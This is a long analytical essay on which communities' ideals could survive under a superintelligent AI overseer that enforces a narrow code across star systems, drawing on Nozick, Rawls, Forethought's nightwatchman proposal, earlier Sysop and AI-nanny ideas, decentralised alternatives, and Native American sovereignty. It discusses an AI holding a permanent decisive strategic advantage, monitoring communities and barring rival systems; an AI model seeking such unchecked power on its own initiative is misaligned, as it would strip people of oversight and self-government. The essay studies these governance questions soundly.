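# Ways of life that cannot coexist with a superintelligent overseer

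## What the overseer is and what neutral rules can mean

Some proposals for the far future place many different self-governing communities under a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. It watches the communities and stops only a few grave wrongs, such as conquest, slavery, torture and the building of weapons that endanger everyone. Each community, whether a village or a star system, decides everything else for itself. In this report, "the overseer" means the AI system and "the code" means the list of rules it enforces.

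In *The Mechanics of Meta-Utopia*, Max Ramsahoye (2026) reviewed the writing of AI alignment researchers, effective altruists and neighbouring groups. He judged that a world of many separate utopias under a common framework has "arguably become the closest to a consensus view" among them of a good future after artificial general intelligence. That is one author's reading of a small literature, but concrete designs exist. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* discusses a plan to put an overseer aboard every craft that leaves to settle another star.

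Some ways of life may not survive under a code of this kind, even if it forbids none of their practices. The code looks neutral because it favors neither the monk nor the merchant, but a people who believe they answer to nobody lose something when an overseer arrives, even one that never acts against them. Political philosophers have debated such losses under the state since the 1970s, and most of the tools for thinking about the overseer come from that debate.

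### Many communities, one enforcer

The best-known statement of the picture is in the last part of Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). The book defends the minimal state, which protects people against force, theft and fraud and does little else. In the last part, Nozick asks whether anyone could find such a state inspiring. He begins from the fact that people differ. *A Framework for Utopia* (Fraser Institute, 2023) quotes his remark that the world he would most like to live in is not precisely the one his reader would choose.

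He turns this into a model, which Ralf Bader reconstructs step by step in *The framework for utopia*. Suppose that anyone can create a world, with its inhabitants, by imagining it. The inhabitants have the same power, so they can stay or leave for a world they imagine themselves. A world is stable when none of its inhabitants can imagine another stable world in which they would rather live. A stable world is therefore the best possible one for each person in it, by that person's own standards. Because standards differ, no single world will be stable with everybody in it, so there have to be many.

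On Earth people cannot imagine worlds into being, but they can found and join associations. Bader points out that the result carries over to associations on two conditions. Members must stay because they like the place, not because somebody forces them to, and moving must involve no expense or trouble, since otherwise people may put up with a second-rate community to avoid moving. The associations exist within a framework that keeps them from coercing one another. Bader calls this framework a meta-association, and Nozick identifies it with the minimal state. People build their own utopias within the framework, which is not itself a utopia.

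Scott Alexander's *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014) presents the same idea as a story. A wizard gives maps of an unknown archipelago and a free ship to any group of like-minded people large enough to start a colony. Conservative Christians settle one island, social-justice activists another, and strict libertarians a third. The wizard then sets up a common government, UniGov, which forbids war between communities and enforces the ban with a military to which every community contributes. UniGov also stops pollution that crosses borders and protects each community from unwanted media, so nobody may import televisions to an island whose people have renounced technology. Above all, it guarantees that anyone can leave. A daughter who no longer wants to live on the Christian island can get a free ticket out at the nearest UniGov embassy, and UniGov destroys her neighbours' city if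 they try to stop her.

Alexander likens UniGov to a night-watchman state that does very little apart from its rules on children and taxes. The rules on children are a large exception. UniGov sets strict laws on child-rearing, and every child must take a class from a UniGov representative about the other communities and how to leave for them. The islanders who renounced technology can keep out television, but they must still admit the teacher. By Bader's standard, these rules already take UniGov beyond the minimal state, because any limit on an association's internal life will disappoint people who wanted an association without that limit. A sect that hopes to raise its children in ignorance of the outside world, for example, could not do so on any island.

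Exit also protects people less than it seems to. Alexander notes that few Americans move abroad, or even to another state, for better policies, because property, friends, family and jobs keep them where they are. Bader's condition about how hard it is to move therefore fails for most people most of the time. And exit only lets people move from one community to another. In the story, a group that could not bear UniGov could still go to the barbarous world outside its reach, but no such place would exist under an overseer that covered every settled star.

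### Conquerors and hermits

Nozick sorts utopians by what they want for other people. Imperialistic utopians favour "the forcing of everyone into one pattern of community" (quoted in Econlib's *Subversive Innovation*). Missionary utopians hope that everyone will adopt their pattern but rely on persuasion. Existential utopians want only for their own kind of community to exist and stay viable, so that those who wish to can live in it. According to the post *The framework is libertarian but any community within it need not be* (2009), missionary and existential utopians ought to support the framework. Imperialistic utopians have reason to oppose it as long as anyone disagrees with them.

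So even without an AI, utopians who want everyone to live their way cannot have the world they want under the framework. It forbids imperialistic behaviour, not imperialistic communities, as Bader points out in correcting earlier readers of Nozick. A sect that believes the whole galaxy should live by its scripture may run its own territory by that scripture and go on believing that everyone else should follow it, but it may not send an army to make them.

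Bader thinks that the framework can count the peaceful community's wish and not the conqueror's without assuming that conquest is wrong. Utopia is supposed to be the best world for each person, so it has to satisfy only preferences that can all be satisfied together. These include preferences about one's own community but not preferences about how strangers live, because satisfying one person's preference about strangers means frustrating someone else's.

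Preferences about the framework itself also fail this test, and they matter much more for life under an overseer. In Bader's account, people can choose their association but not their meta-association, the framework itself, and every meta-association imposes its ideals on those who would have preferred a different one. He counts these preferences as other-regarding, like the conqueror's, because a framework governs dealings between members of different communities.

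The grouping is logically sound but morally rather odd. A conqueror wants to rule strangers, while a community of hermits that wants no power above it has no wish to control or harm anybody. Its wish still clashes with that of a neighbour who wants protection, because a protector that did not watch the hermits' valley could not promise that nobody was building a weapon there. Bader explains why somebody must lose in such a case, but gives no reason to think of the hermits as aggressors. Their complaint may therefore need a separate answer, even if the argument answers the conqueror's.

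### Neutral in aim, unequal in effect

People usually defend a common framework by saying that its rules are neutral. John Rawls distinguished several meanings of "neutral" in *The Priority of Right and Ideas of the Good* (1988) and again in the fifth lecture of *Political Liberalism*.

A procedure is procedurally neutral if it can be justified without appealing to moral values, or by appealing only to thin ones such as impartiality and consistency. Rawls did not claim that his own theory was neutral in this sense, since its principles of justice plainly have moral content. The code could not be procedurally neutral either, because a ban on slavery rests on the judgement that slavery is wrong, which a slaveholding society would dispute.

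Neutrality of aim is a weaker requirement. The rules must not be intended to favour any particular religion or philosophy of life, and citizens who differ on such matters must generally be able to endorse them. Rawls did claim this kind of neutrality, and a well-drafted code could have it.

Neutrality of effect, the strictest standard, requires rules that leave every way of life equally easy to live and to pass on. Rawls gave it up as impracticable because any set of basic institutions, just or unjust, encourages some ways of life and discourages others. He distinguished two ways this discouragement can happen. A way of life may conflict directly with the principles of justice, as one built on slavery does, or it may be permissible but fail to attract followers under free conditions. His example of the second is a religion that can survive only if it controls the state and can suppress its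 competitors. In a free society, it will dwindle to a small group or vanish.

Rawls credits the historian of ideas Isaiah Berlin with the theme behind this, that there is no social world without loss. Berlin held that values are objective, that there are too many of them for any one society to hold, and that no workable set of institutions has room for them all. It follows that ways of life can disappear even when they have value. Rawls accepts this and allows that we may rightly mourn some of them, but he denies that their disappearance amounts, by itself, to arbitrary bias or injustice.

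In *Liberal Neutrality* (2012), Alan Patten adapts from Joseph Raz two measures of how well a way of life is doing: its popularity, or how many people follow it, and its realizability, or how easily those people can live it. Following Will Kymlicka, he then tests familiar liberal policies against neutrality of effect, the demand that policies affect all ways of life equally. Freedom of religion and association makes it harder for dull or unpopular ways of life to keep their members than it would be under laws that stopped them from leaving. A fair distribution of wealth makes life harder for people with expensive tastes. Both policies violate neutrality of effect, as does nearly every other policy, yet hardly any liberal thinks that people with dull ways of life or expensive tastes are owed compensation.

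An example of Patten's shows why. A town opens a field to any group that signs up. Many residents want to play softball and only a handful want to play cricket, so the softball players get their games and the cricketers never have enough people for a match. The results are very unequal, but the cricketers have the same right to the field as everyone else. To make the outcomes equal, the town would have to force reluctant residents to play cricket, or keep the softball players off the field until they were equally frustrated.

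Neutrality of aim is not enough either. Patten imagines legislators who establish the majority's religion without believing in it, purely because an official church will make the state more respected. They don't aim to promote that faith for its own sake, but minorities still have an obvious complaint. He therefore proposes a further standard, neutrality of treatment, which requires the state to accommodate rival ways of life equally in the benefits and burdens it assigns, whatever the effects. A code that exempted every community founded before a certain year, for administrative convenience, would satisfy neutrality of aim but not neutrality of treatment.

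So an unequal effect is a reason to look further, but doesn't by itself show that a society is unjust. Rawls says a liberal society would be unjustly biased if unjust conditions allowed only individualistic ways of life to last, or led them to crowd out religious and communal ones altogether. Critics can fairly reply that this tests the framework by its own standards, since Rawls also holds that there is no measure of "sufficient space" for ways of life apart from a reasonable conception of justice.

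Rawls made this defence for a constitutional democracy, where coercive power is the power of free and equal citizens acting as a body. Someone whose way of life fades there has at least a share in making the laws under which it fades. An overseer's power is not the citizens' own unless the communities keep some real control over it, and a superintelligence that nobody can resist is hard to control. His argument therefore justifies the contents of the code fairly well, but it does much less to justify an enforcer that stands above every community.

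### Forty inspections and none

A hypothetical example shows how the two differ. Suppose the code requires the overseer to inspect every large factory once a year, because large factories could make weapons. If each inspection halts a factory for two days, an engineering community with forty large factories loses eighty factory-days a year, while a farming community with no large factories loses none.

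The rule is neutral in aim, since its purpose is to prevent attacks, not to discourage engineering. It also treats the communities alike, requiring one inspection for every large factory. But its effect is very unequal, because the engineers get forty inspections and the farmers get none. The overseer could even this out by making forty pointless visits to the farmers, requiring them to compensate the engineers for a danger that arises only in the engineers' factories, or ending inspections, which would leave the farmers exposed to whatever the factories might make. None of these is fairer than the original rule. The engineers may have a good case for shorter inspections, but the difference in numbers does not in itself make the rule unjust.

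The communities also differ in what they care about. The engineers want to build things, and apart from the eighty days they hardly notice the overseer. The farmers have a founding belief that no power on Earth or off it stands above the village assembly. The overseer has never visited them and never will, because they do nothing that the code regulates. But they all know that it is there, and that if the assembly ever voted for something the code forbids, the vote would not stand. Measuring the burden by counting inspections would miss what the farmers have lost.

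The engineers suffer a loss from the rules, meaning that the code forbids or burdens something their way of life involves. A new rule can remove this kind of loss, though it reduces security somewhat. The farmers suffer a loss from presence, meaning that the overseer's existence harms their way of life even if they fully obey the code and the overseer never acts against them. Changing the code can't remove this loss unless the change abolishes the overseer.

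The farmers' trouble is that their founding belief describes a world without a higher power, and the overseer is one. Their case also does not fit well into either of the routes that Rawls described. They oppress nobody, so they do not conflict with justice as slaveholders do. They need not lack recruits either, since every child in the village might grow up devoted to the belief.

### Four features and a test

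Four features of an overseer can cause loss from presence. First, it has the final say when it and a community disagree about what the code requires. Second, it holds a monopoly of force between communities, so no community's safety ultimately depends on its own arms. Third, it monitors communities, because it cannot stop a forbidden weapon without knowing who is building one. Fourth, it bars communities from developing any system strong enough to resist it, since such a system could bring down the whole arrangement.

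UniGov has most of these in a milder form. Its soldiers come from the communities' contributions, so a large enough group of communities could in principle deprive it of soldiers by refusing to contribute. A superintelligence cannot be pressured this way if it has a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in power so great that no rival or coalition could resist it. The ban on rivals makes that lead permanent.

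Sovereignty conflicts with the overseer's final say, self-defence with its monopoly of force, technological independence with its bar on rivals, and privacy with its monitoring. The ideal of having no master conflicts with all four, because on one influential view of freedom a person is dominated, and so unfree, whenever somebody has the power to interfere arbitrarily in their choices, even if that power is never used.

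The test is meant to show whether the overseer's presence alone harms an ideal. It therefore assumes that the overseer is benevolent, makes no mistakes and never intervenes, and that nobody can seize or corrupt it. These assumptions are very generous, and no one has shown how to build such a system, but they are useful because better engineering cannot remove any loss that remains under them.

Assuming that the overseer never intervenes is not enough, because an overseer that everyone fears might never need to act. A clan that gives up raiding because it knows its raids would fail has lost something because of the rules, even though nobody ever stopped a raid. The test therefore also includes the assumption that the community neither does nor wants to do anything the code forbids.

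Given these assumptions, there are three possible verdicts on an ideal. It is untouched if people can live it as before, as the farmers can go on ploughing and keeping their feast days. It is weakened if people can still live it but it loses some of its former support. Suppose the farmers' young men have always drilled as a militia. They may go on drilling under the overseer, but the drill no longer protects anyone, and in a generation or two it may turn into a pageant or stop. An ideal is ruled out if its own content requires that no such overseer exist, as the founding belief about the village assembly does.

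These verdicts rest on different kinds of evidence. Careful reading can often settle whether an ideal is ruled out, because that depends on what the ideal means. Whether it is weakened depends on what people still care about once their old reasons for caring are gone. Reasoning alone can't establish that, so we have to look at communities that have lived under something comparable.

Whether a community's ideal can survive under the overseer also depends a good deal on how the community states it. "We make our own laws at home" describes internal self-government, which may remain intact if the overseer never intervenes. Full sovereignty, as in "No one stands above us, and we defend ourselves", is impossible as soon as the overseer is in place. Many peoples have said both and had no reason to distinguish them until a stronger power arrived.

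## The nightwatchman proposal for self-governing star systems

In August 2026 Forethought, a research organisation that studies how humanity might handle superintelligence, proposed the most concrete design for an overseer. It would put an AI "nightwatchman", named after Nozick's minimal state, in every star system that people from Earth ever settle. Colonists could live under any government they liked, as long as they did not seize what belonged to others, endanger the universe or create suffering on a vast scale. Forethought admits that this arrangement would not accommodate some people's ideals, and most of its remedies deal with only part of the problem.

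### From launch to colony

Under the proposal, no probe may leave the solar system without a copy of the overseer aboard, so people must first agree on its design and on the code. Forethought is willing to delay departure until they do, perhaps until technology is close to its physical limits and scientists know which dangers are real. In a footnote, Forethought allows that a slow probe, or one that cannot copy itself, threatens nobody. But the overseer must be in place before the launch of any craft that could win a race to settle other stars or cause a galaxy-scale catastrophe. Nobody yet knows which craft could do so, and an overseer sent later might find the colonists too far ahead to catch or too strong to control.

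Once the probe arrives, the overseer keeps a decisive strategic advantage over the colony, which may require it to monitor industrial growth and the creation of new superintelligences. Colonists may build superintelligences, but each one must either share the overseer's aims or be unable to interfere with it. The overseer, or a delegate it trusts, also audits how people use computers and other resources, because a colony could break the code entirely inside its computers.

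When colonists want to settle another star, the overseer inspects their probe. It allows the launch only if the probe carries a copy of the overseer and the launch follows any rules against wasteful racing. Colonies with an overseer can therefore found only colonies that also have one. If even one probe escapes without a copy, every settlement descended from it lies outside the code.

The overseers therefore have to be extraordinarily reliable. Forethought wants the expected number of failures, across all civilisations and the whole future, to be far below one. It pictures billions of galaxies with millions of star systems in each, or at least 10<sup>15</sup> systems. If each overseer had a one-in-a-trillion chance of ever failing, about a thousand would fail. To reduce the expected number of failures to 0.01, each overseer's chance of failing would have to be one in 10<sup>17</sup>. Forethought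 accepts that no engineer can achieve this today, but hopes that backups, error correction and mathematical proofs that the software is correct will make it possible.

The overseer would also enforce agreements between colonists who asked it to. Suppose that Earl, on Earth, promises to spend some of his resources on hedonium, which is matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. In return Andy, in the Andromeda galaxy, promises to run computer copies of Earl. From a distance, Earl cannot tell whether Andy's machines are running Earls or hedonium. If Andy cheats, the news takes two million years to arrive, and Earl will have kept his side of the deal all that time. With an overseer at each end, both men could ask for the deal to be binding. Forethought suggests, more tentatively, that overseers might also collect taxes for research, defence against aliens and other things that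 benefit everybody.

Finally, the code can change. Every overseer adopts a new prohibition if everyone votes for it, and learns to look for any newly discovered way to destroy the universe. Forethought does not specify who votes or how. Our galaxy is about 100,000 light-years wide and no message can travel faster than light, so a vote across it would take many times longer than writing has existed. Some settlements will eventually drift too far away to receive the result.

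This power to amend matters a great deal to the farmers who believe nothing stands above their village assembly. Under a fixed code, they would at least know where the assembly's authority ends. If strangers can amend the code, they can move that limit by a vote held elsewhere. Forethought still has a good reason to allow amendments, because a code that nobody could change would preserve its drafters' mistakes for ever. But if the code is too easy to change, people with bad intentions could rewrite it.

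### Why a peaceful galaxy might still need watching

Forethought considers a future in which space favours defence, so each star system can govern itself without much fear of conquest by its neighbours. This removes the most obvious reason for an overseer, but Forethought argues that one colony could still do enormous harm to the others or to its own inhabitants.

If whoever reaches a star first may keep it, everyone has a reason to hurry, even if that means burning much of a star's energy to send more probes at closer to the speed of light. Such a race would favour "locust" cultures that want only to acquire and consume. Forethought isn't sure how much waste is physically possible, but in the worst case a race could destroy a large part of the stars' value.

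A reckless colony might also destroy everyone. Forethought's example is vacuum decay, in which empty space changes to a more stable state and a bubble of destruction spreads at the speed of light. No one knows whether it could be triggered. Damon Binder, whom Forethought cites, estimates a chance of about 25 per cent that a civilisation with the most advanced possible technology could do so deliberately.

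A malevolent or misguided colony could also create far more suffering than factory farming does on Earth. Strong defences make this danger worse because they keep out rescuers as well as conquerors.

Any single colony may be very unlikely to do these things, but there would be a huge number of colonies, each drifting away from its parent culture. Forethought therefore calls such disasters a statistical inevitability. It makes an exception for vacuum decay, because no number of attempts will succeed if physics forbids it.

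Enforcement between star systems has to be local and has to prevent crimes, whereas states on Earth can often deal with a crime after it has happened. News of a conquest might take millions of years to travel between galaxies. Forethought cites Kevin Kohler's observation that empires have held together with delays of up to about three months, the time a ship took to sail from England to Australia in the nineteenth century. Once the news arrived, the neighbours would have to mount an expedition using resources that each would prefer to put into its own defences. After vacuum decay, nobody would be left to punish those responsible.

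Forethought credits an earlier version of the idea to a long comment by Avi Parrack on the Effective Altruism Forum. Parrack came to a similar view reluctantly. He had opposed serious space governance because he feared tyranny and the permanent lock-in of bad rules. He began to change his mind when he concluded that strong defences would not be enough to prevent catastrophe, and that people might be able to define "catastrophe" and "tyranny" loosely enough to amend the definitions later.

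The argument is strong, but its parts justify different kinds of overseer. Preventing a wasteful race would only require inspecting departing probes until every reachable star has an owner. Preventing vacuum decay would require monitoring any equipment that could trigger it, which may be a few giant installations, and the danger may turn out not to exist. Suffering could occur in any large computer at any time, so preventing it would require inspecting the inside of colonies for as long as they exist. A community that values its privacy could accept inspections of its probes but refuse inspections inside the colony. However, the same refusal would leave the victims of a cruel colony unprotected, and their rulers are unlikely to have asked them whether they wanted inspections.

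### Earlier protectors

People have imagined machines that keep the peace for at least sixty years. In 1966, D. F. Parkhill, writing about the future of shared computing, noted that the United States was linking the command systems of its army, navy and air force with those of other agencies, including the CIA. He thought the Soviet Union might be doing the same, and that in a more rational world the two countries could connect their systems into one "peace-control system" under the United Nations. It would police arms-control agreements and direct peacekeeping forces, but governments would still control the computers.

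Eliezer Yudkowsky's "Sysop" (short for system operator, the person who runs a shared computer) was a protector that made its own decisions. His *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) has a section on the Sysop, and its opening pages mention a superintelligence that acts as an "operating system" for all the matter in a solar system. In March 2001, Jim Fehlinger argued on a mailing list that a Sysop that ran forever might change in some unforeseen way and need correcting, unless someone had programmed it to stop once the people in its care had developed far enough. Yudkowsky rejected the word "programmed" because he thought of the Sysop as a friendly superintelligence that had chosen its own course. He relied on the protector's own judgement, whereas Forethought's safeguard relies on proof that the overseer cannot exceed its instructions.

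Early objections to the Sysop still apply. Yudkowsky presented the idea around 2001 to an audience of five, who told him that a benevolent dictator is still a dictator, according to *The Sysop and the Cassandra*, which summarises one attendee's recollection more than twenty years later. In an exchange headed *Sysops and enlightened despots*, one writer argued that a ruling AI would have to handle about as much information as the whole society it watched, so the society would have to either stop growing more complex or devote most of its resources to monitoring itself. The other writer doubted that the ruler needed to be so complex. Forethought's design avoids some of this burden by concentrating on large industry and computing, which are easier to monitor than everything.

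In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed an AI protector that would serve for a limited term. It would be about as far above human intelligence as humans are above apes, and it would have access to worldwide surveillance and control a vast number of robots. It would prevent people from developing technology that threatened its work, and it would strongly avoid doing anything that a large majority of humans would oppose if they knew of it in advance. Goertzel described himself as a rebel who hates bosses, but he defended the nanny much as he defended government, as offensive but made necessary by human nature.

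The time limit and the deference to the majority would do little to protect the farmers' freedom. A large majority of humans might well approve of an authority above the village assembly. The nanny must hand control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years, so the assembly would then have a new superior.

### Who settles the stars, and under what rules

Forethought took the nightwatchman from a passing remark in the space supplement to *AI 2040*, a July 2026 scenario by the AI Futures Project. Its writers present the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the United States and China jointly slow the development of AI and reach superintelligence in 2040. Scott Alexander, who helped write the scenario, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) that people first hand control of the "sovereignty layer" of government to AI systems they have good reason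 to trust, while keeping the "policy layer" for themselves. An American president still runs the country day to day, but the AI controls the nuclear missiles and refuses to launch them if someone attempts a coup and tries to fire them for no reason.

Americans and Chinese would therefore give up full sovereignty but keep their internal self-government well before anybody settled another star. They would knowingly accept this to avoid nuclear war and the collapse of their agreement on AI. A colonist born under an overseer ten thousand years later would inherit the arrangement without having chosen it.

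The scenario's epilogue and supplement discuss ways to share out what lies beyond the solar system. One is to give people claims that they could sell for assets on Earth, perhaps after a waiting period. Others are to release a tenth of the resources now, a tenth after a century and a tenth after a millennium, or to reserve a tenth for people who have behaved altruistically. Alexander reports that the team left this material out of the main text because they feared that a discussion of how to auction galaxies would put off policymakers in Washington.

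One critic objects that poorer people would sell their claims early and leave a rich minority owning most of the universe, much as Russians sold their privatisation vouchers cheaply after the fall of the Soviet Union. He proposes claims that nobody can sell. Such sales would also affect ways of life, because a sect that sold its claim in a bad year would lose its chance of having its own star and would have to practise its faith on somebody else's property.

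Other readers argued about the settlers' beliefs. One doubted that it was wise to hand large parts of the universe to religious fundamentalists and other fanatics. A defender answered that the scenario forbids slavery and torture and might also guarantee people the right to leave. He added that the main alternative to tolerance was an all-out struggle over whose values would fill the universe, and that "live and let live" had worked better than wars of religion. He also did not expect dogmatic settlers to keep the same beliefs for more than a few thousand years.

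His opponent replied that AI could stop the drift. Once believers can tell an AI assistant to keep them faithful, some will, and others will copy them to prove their loyalty. The defender expected this to be rare, but suggested a further rule that nobody may bind themselves permanently without some awareness of what they are giving up.

The suggested ban on uninformed permanent vows shows how easily a short code grows. Unlike a ban on slavery and torture, which leaves nearly every religious community alone, it would affect schools and monasteries, because someone has to decide how much a novice must know about other lives before a vow counts as informed. It might be a good rule, and UniGov's compulsory class on other communities has a similar purpose. But for a community whose faith depends on ignorance of the alternatives, the rule itself would cause a loss, and the original code contained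 no such rule.

Even the ban on torture needs interpretation. The supplement concedes that a superintelligence might have to reflect for some time on where torture and slavery begin. It also discusses what counts as a negative experience and whether suffering might be acceptable when it is necessary for a strongly positive life. Whether the ban covers an order of monks who fast and scourge themselves depends on how that exception is interpreted. If the overseer has the final say, it will decide.

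### What the remedies mend

Forethought acknowledges that its design is "incompatible with some conceptions of freedom, self-determination, or privacy" and plausibly lowers the value of the future for people who hold those conceptions. It describes this reduction as inherent, which means the loss comes from the overseer's presence itself.

Another drawback is that identical overseers would share any flaw, and each one holds overwhelming power over a star system. Forethought considers building them to different designs, but notes that more designs mean more chances for one to be faulty. Suppose each design has an independent 1 per cent chance of a serious flaw. With a single design, there is a 1 per cent chance of losing every colony. With a hundred designs, each guarding a hundredth of the colonies, the chance that at least one is flawed rises to about 63 per cent, but each flawed design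 exposes only a hundredth of the colonies. Using many designs is worth considering if the danger is cruelty, which stays within the colony where it occurs. It would be far worse than using one if the danger is vacuum decay, because a single unguarded colony could destroy all the others.

Forethought mainly proposes to protect freedom by keeping the code narrow. The overseer should act only against harms on a galactic scale and leave everything else to the inhabitants. Forethought compares this with turning the whole universe into hedonium, or letting a wise AI make every important decision in each star system, and thinks the nightwatchman may involve close to the least lock-in that could avoid catastrophe.

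A narrow code protects people from laws they would hate. It does much less for people who object to having an enforcer at all, because enforcing three prohibitions against a whole star system takes nearly as much power as enforcing three hundred. The farmers' assembly would be free to decide almost every question, but it would not be the highest authority on any of them, since the overseer would determine which questions the assembly could not decide. The farmers would also compare their situation with having no overseer, not with a universe of hedonium.

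Forethought also proposes matching the strictness of surveillance to the danger. Checks on the taxes that pay for public goods can be lax, because a few people avoiding them would not threaten the universe, but checks against vacuum decay must be extremely strict. Forethought thinks the overseer would plausibly have to monitor every large industrial facility, but hopes it won't have to track individuals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom once imagined a much harsher arrangement, in which everybody would wear a "freedom tag" that continuously recorded what they saw and heard.

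Watching only large factories would spare the farmers most of the surveillance, though probably not all of it. The overseer must first know where the large factories are and must notice any attempt to blind it, so it needs at least a rough picture of every valley, including those that contain only wheat fields. How detailed the picture must be depends on how small a dangerous machine can be, which is a question of physics that a constitution cannot settle. If a laboratory the size of a barn could threaten a galaxy, the overseer would have to inspect barns.

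The remedy that sounds most generous is for the overseers to shut themselves down once the expansion of the universe has cut off all contact between distant galaxies, since a disaster in one could then no longer reach the rest. Forethought points out that on some plausible theories of cosmology, the great majority of all lives will come after this point. If civilisation first lay dormant for billions of years, even fewer people would ever live under surveillance.

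Counting lives in this way leaves out what happens to traditions. The galaxies will not separate for on the order of a hundred billion years. A people who governed themselves without a superior for a thousand years, and then lived under one for a hundred billion, will not return to their old way of life when the overseer shuts down. There may be nobody left who remembers it. Others might invent something like it, which would be good for them, but the old way of life would not have survived. Switching off the overseer would also leave colonies within the same galaxy exposed to one another. Forethought concedes that it would not prevent cruelty either, so if suffering is the main reason for having overseers, there is never a right time to turn them off.

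The strategy essay *How to Make the Future Better*, also from Forethought, has a part on keeping humanity's options open. The nightwatchman fits that aim only if people can still correct it, which is another reason it matters who may update the code.

Forethought's last remedy is an overseer that provably sticks to a precise task and learns no more than the task requires. It agrees that no government today should have such power, because tools for finding terrorists can also be used to find dissidents, but it expects that engineers will eventually be able to build AI systems with these limits. It calls this a crux, and would probably oppose its own plan without strong guarantees that the overseer would enforce only the narrow code.

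A proof of this kind would be very valuable, because the farmers could stop worrying that the overseer might some day take a dislike to them or that a tyrant might turn it against his enemies. But a proof shows only that a program meets its specification, not that the specification defines torture correctly or that future voters will keep the list short. If the proof covers only the present code, the guarantee doesn't extend to updates. The test in this report already assumes a reliable overseer, so even a perfect proof would not resolve the farmers' original complaint.

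### Doing without an overseer

Some writers would rather not build a single protector. In Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026), the computer scientist Boaz Barak, who works on AI safety, argues that no one entity should be in charge or have a monopoly on intelligence, not even a well-behaved AI. He thinks the United States has lasted 250 years because of its checks and balances, not because its presidents were saints. He also doubts that centralised means can produce a decentralised future, since revolutions that concentrate power to free people often end in authoritarian rule.

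Barak acknowledges the risks. He says that there were Soviet spies in the McCarthy years and that the surveillance Edward Snowden revealed was partly aimed at real terrorists. But looking back, he believes the loss of freedom was not worth it. He wants people to invest in safeguards and learn from experience how large the dangers are and how well the safeguards work. He warns that trying to eliminate every risk would fail and would take away people's liberty.

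Barak writes about the next few decades on Earth, where Forethought largely agrees with him about governments. The two disagree about what to do when a mistake could be final. A country can survive a few spies and learn from overreacting to them, but vacuum decay would leave no one alive to learn from it. Barak's side can answer that creating an overseer could also be a final mistake. If its code is wrong, the error is in force at every star, and no free society is left outside to show people what they are missing.

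Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, proposes a more detailed alternative in which many AI systems of limited scope each look after one community, such as a city or the people along a river. She calls them *kami*, after the local spirits of Japanese tradition. No system would have authority over the others. Where their areas overlapped, they would coordinate, and a larger system might convene them for a while without becoming their permanent head. People could inspect their system, contest its decisions and leave. A community that changed its values could rewrite its system's policy in plain language.

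This would be close to ideal for the farmers, because their AI would answer to the assembly, which would keep the final say. Tang's critics doubt that this arrangement could last. They argue that a system with unlimited ambitions will tend to gain power over those that stay within bounds, and that it takes only one group to build such a system, on purpose or by accident. Tang accepts that this is true where attack is easier than defence, so she proposes developing technology that makes defence easier, which would make cooperation within limits the stronger strategy.

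Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, makes the general case for this approach. He wants people to speed up the development of technologies that protect without threatening, such as better defences against epidemics and cyberattacks, because communities that can protect themselves have less need of a central power. Of the alternatives, this one best supports the ideal of self-defence, because a village militia would again have something to guard, using tools such as filters and firewalls.

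Christine Peterson, Mark Miller and Allison Duettmann think civilisation, in which many parties pursue their own aims and check one another, already serves human values fairly well. In their view, no designed set of goals would clearly do better, so people should strengthen this process rather than replace it. They favour having many parties monitor dangerous technology instead of a single central watcher. They also suggest gradually distributing tradable rights to unclaimed resources in space, an idea also found in *AI 2040*.

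Decentralised monitoring would remove the monopoly of force and the single final judge, but it would not give anyone much privacy. A village that has to convince forty suspicious neighbours that it is harmless may have to allow more inspections than a village monitored by a single discreet machine. Forethought's overseer could therefore be the better choice for hermits who care more about privacy than about being free from a ruler.

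Tang and Buterin place great weight on defence. Forethought's argument is strongest here, because it gives reasons for an overseer even if defence is as good as they hope. Better shields do not stop a bubble that destroys the space they occupy, or protect someone from a tormentor behind the same shield. A supporter of decentralisation has to say either that such cases will be rarer than Forethought expects, or that some of them must be accepted to have a world without a master. The second answer is honest, but the victims of the cruel colonies would suffer the harm while the farmers enjoyed the benefit.

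The decentralists have a stronger case where the danger depends on facts that nobody knows yet. If vacuum decay is impossible, much of the case for an unchallengeable power disappears. The rest concerns waste and suffering, for which partial remedies are worth having. Forethought's suggestion to postpone settlement until scientists understand the dangers would help resolve the question. Both sides could welcome the delay, but it would require someone able to stop anyone from leaving early.

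## Native American nations under United States law: self-government without full sovereignty

The farmers who recognise no authority above their village assembly are imaginary, but several hundred Native American nations in the United States did once govern themselves with no higher authority, and they have since lost that independence. They still run courts, collect taxes and decide who belongs to them, but Congress claims the power to override almost any of their decisions. Two centuries of lawsuits show in detail what a people keeps and loses when somebody else has the final say.

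### What a fully sovereign people can do

The usual modern standard for full sovereignty is the United Nations Charter of 1945. Under Article 2, members are equally sovereign, and none may threaten or use force against another's territory or political independence. The UN may not intervene in a country's domestic affairs unless the Security Council is acting against a threat to peace. Article 51 preserves every member's right to defend itself against an armed attack, alone or with allies, until the Council has taken the necessary measures.

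Full sovereignty is a legal status and does not depend on strength. Iceland has about 390,000 people and no army, but it belongs to the United Nations, makes treaties with other countries and could raise an army if it wished. The Navajo Nation has about as many citizens and its own president, legislature and courts, but it can do none of these things.

### How protection became complete power

By the 1820s, the Cherokees had a written constitution, borrowed largely from the American one, with a legislature, an executive and courts. Georgia wanted their land, and according to the complaint summarised in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Cherokee Nation v. State of Georgia* (1831), it passed laws in 1828 and 1829 that divided the Cherokee country among five Georgia counties and annulled Cherokee law. Any Cherokee officer who carried out a death sentence under Cherokee law could be hanged for murder.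 When the Cherokees asked the president for the protection their treaties promised, he replied that he had no power to protect them against Georgia's laws.

The Cherokees sued Georgia in the Supreme Court as a foreign state, because the Constitution allows the Court to hear cases between foreign states and American ones. In *Cherokee Nation v. Georgia*, Chief Justice John Marshall agreed that they were a state, capable of governing themselves and of maintaining relations of peace and war. But he held that they were not a foreign state, because their land lay inside the borders that the United States claimed and their treaties placed them under American protection. The Court therefore could not hear their case. Marshall called the tribes "domestic dependent nations" and compared their relation to the United States to that of a ward to a guardian.

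On this view, the tribes lost some powers as soon as they came under the United States, however well they governed themselves. Marshall wrote that Americans would treat any foreign attempt to acquire Indian land, or to form a political connection with a tribe, as an act of hostility. The tribes therefore could not choose their own allies, which left them without an independent foreign policy. As wards of the United States, they also could not lawfully go to war against it or anyone else.

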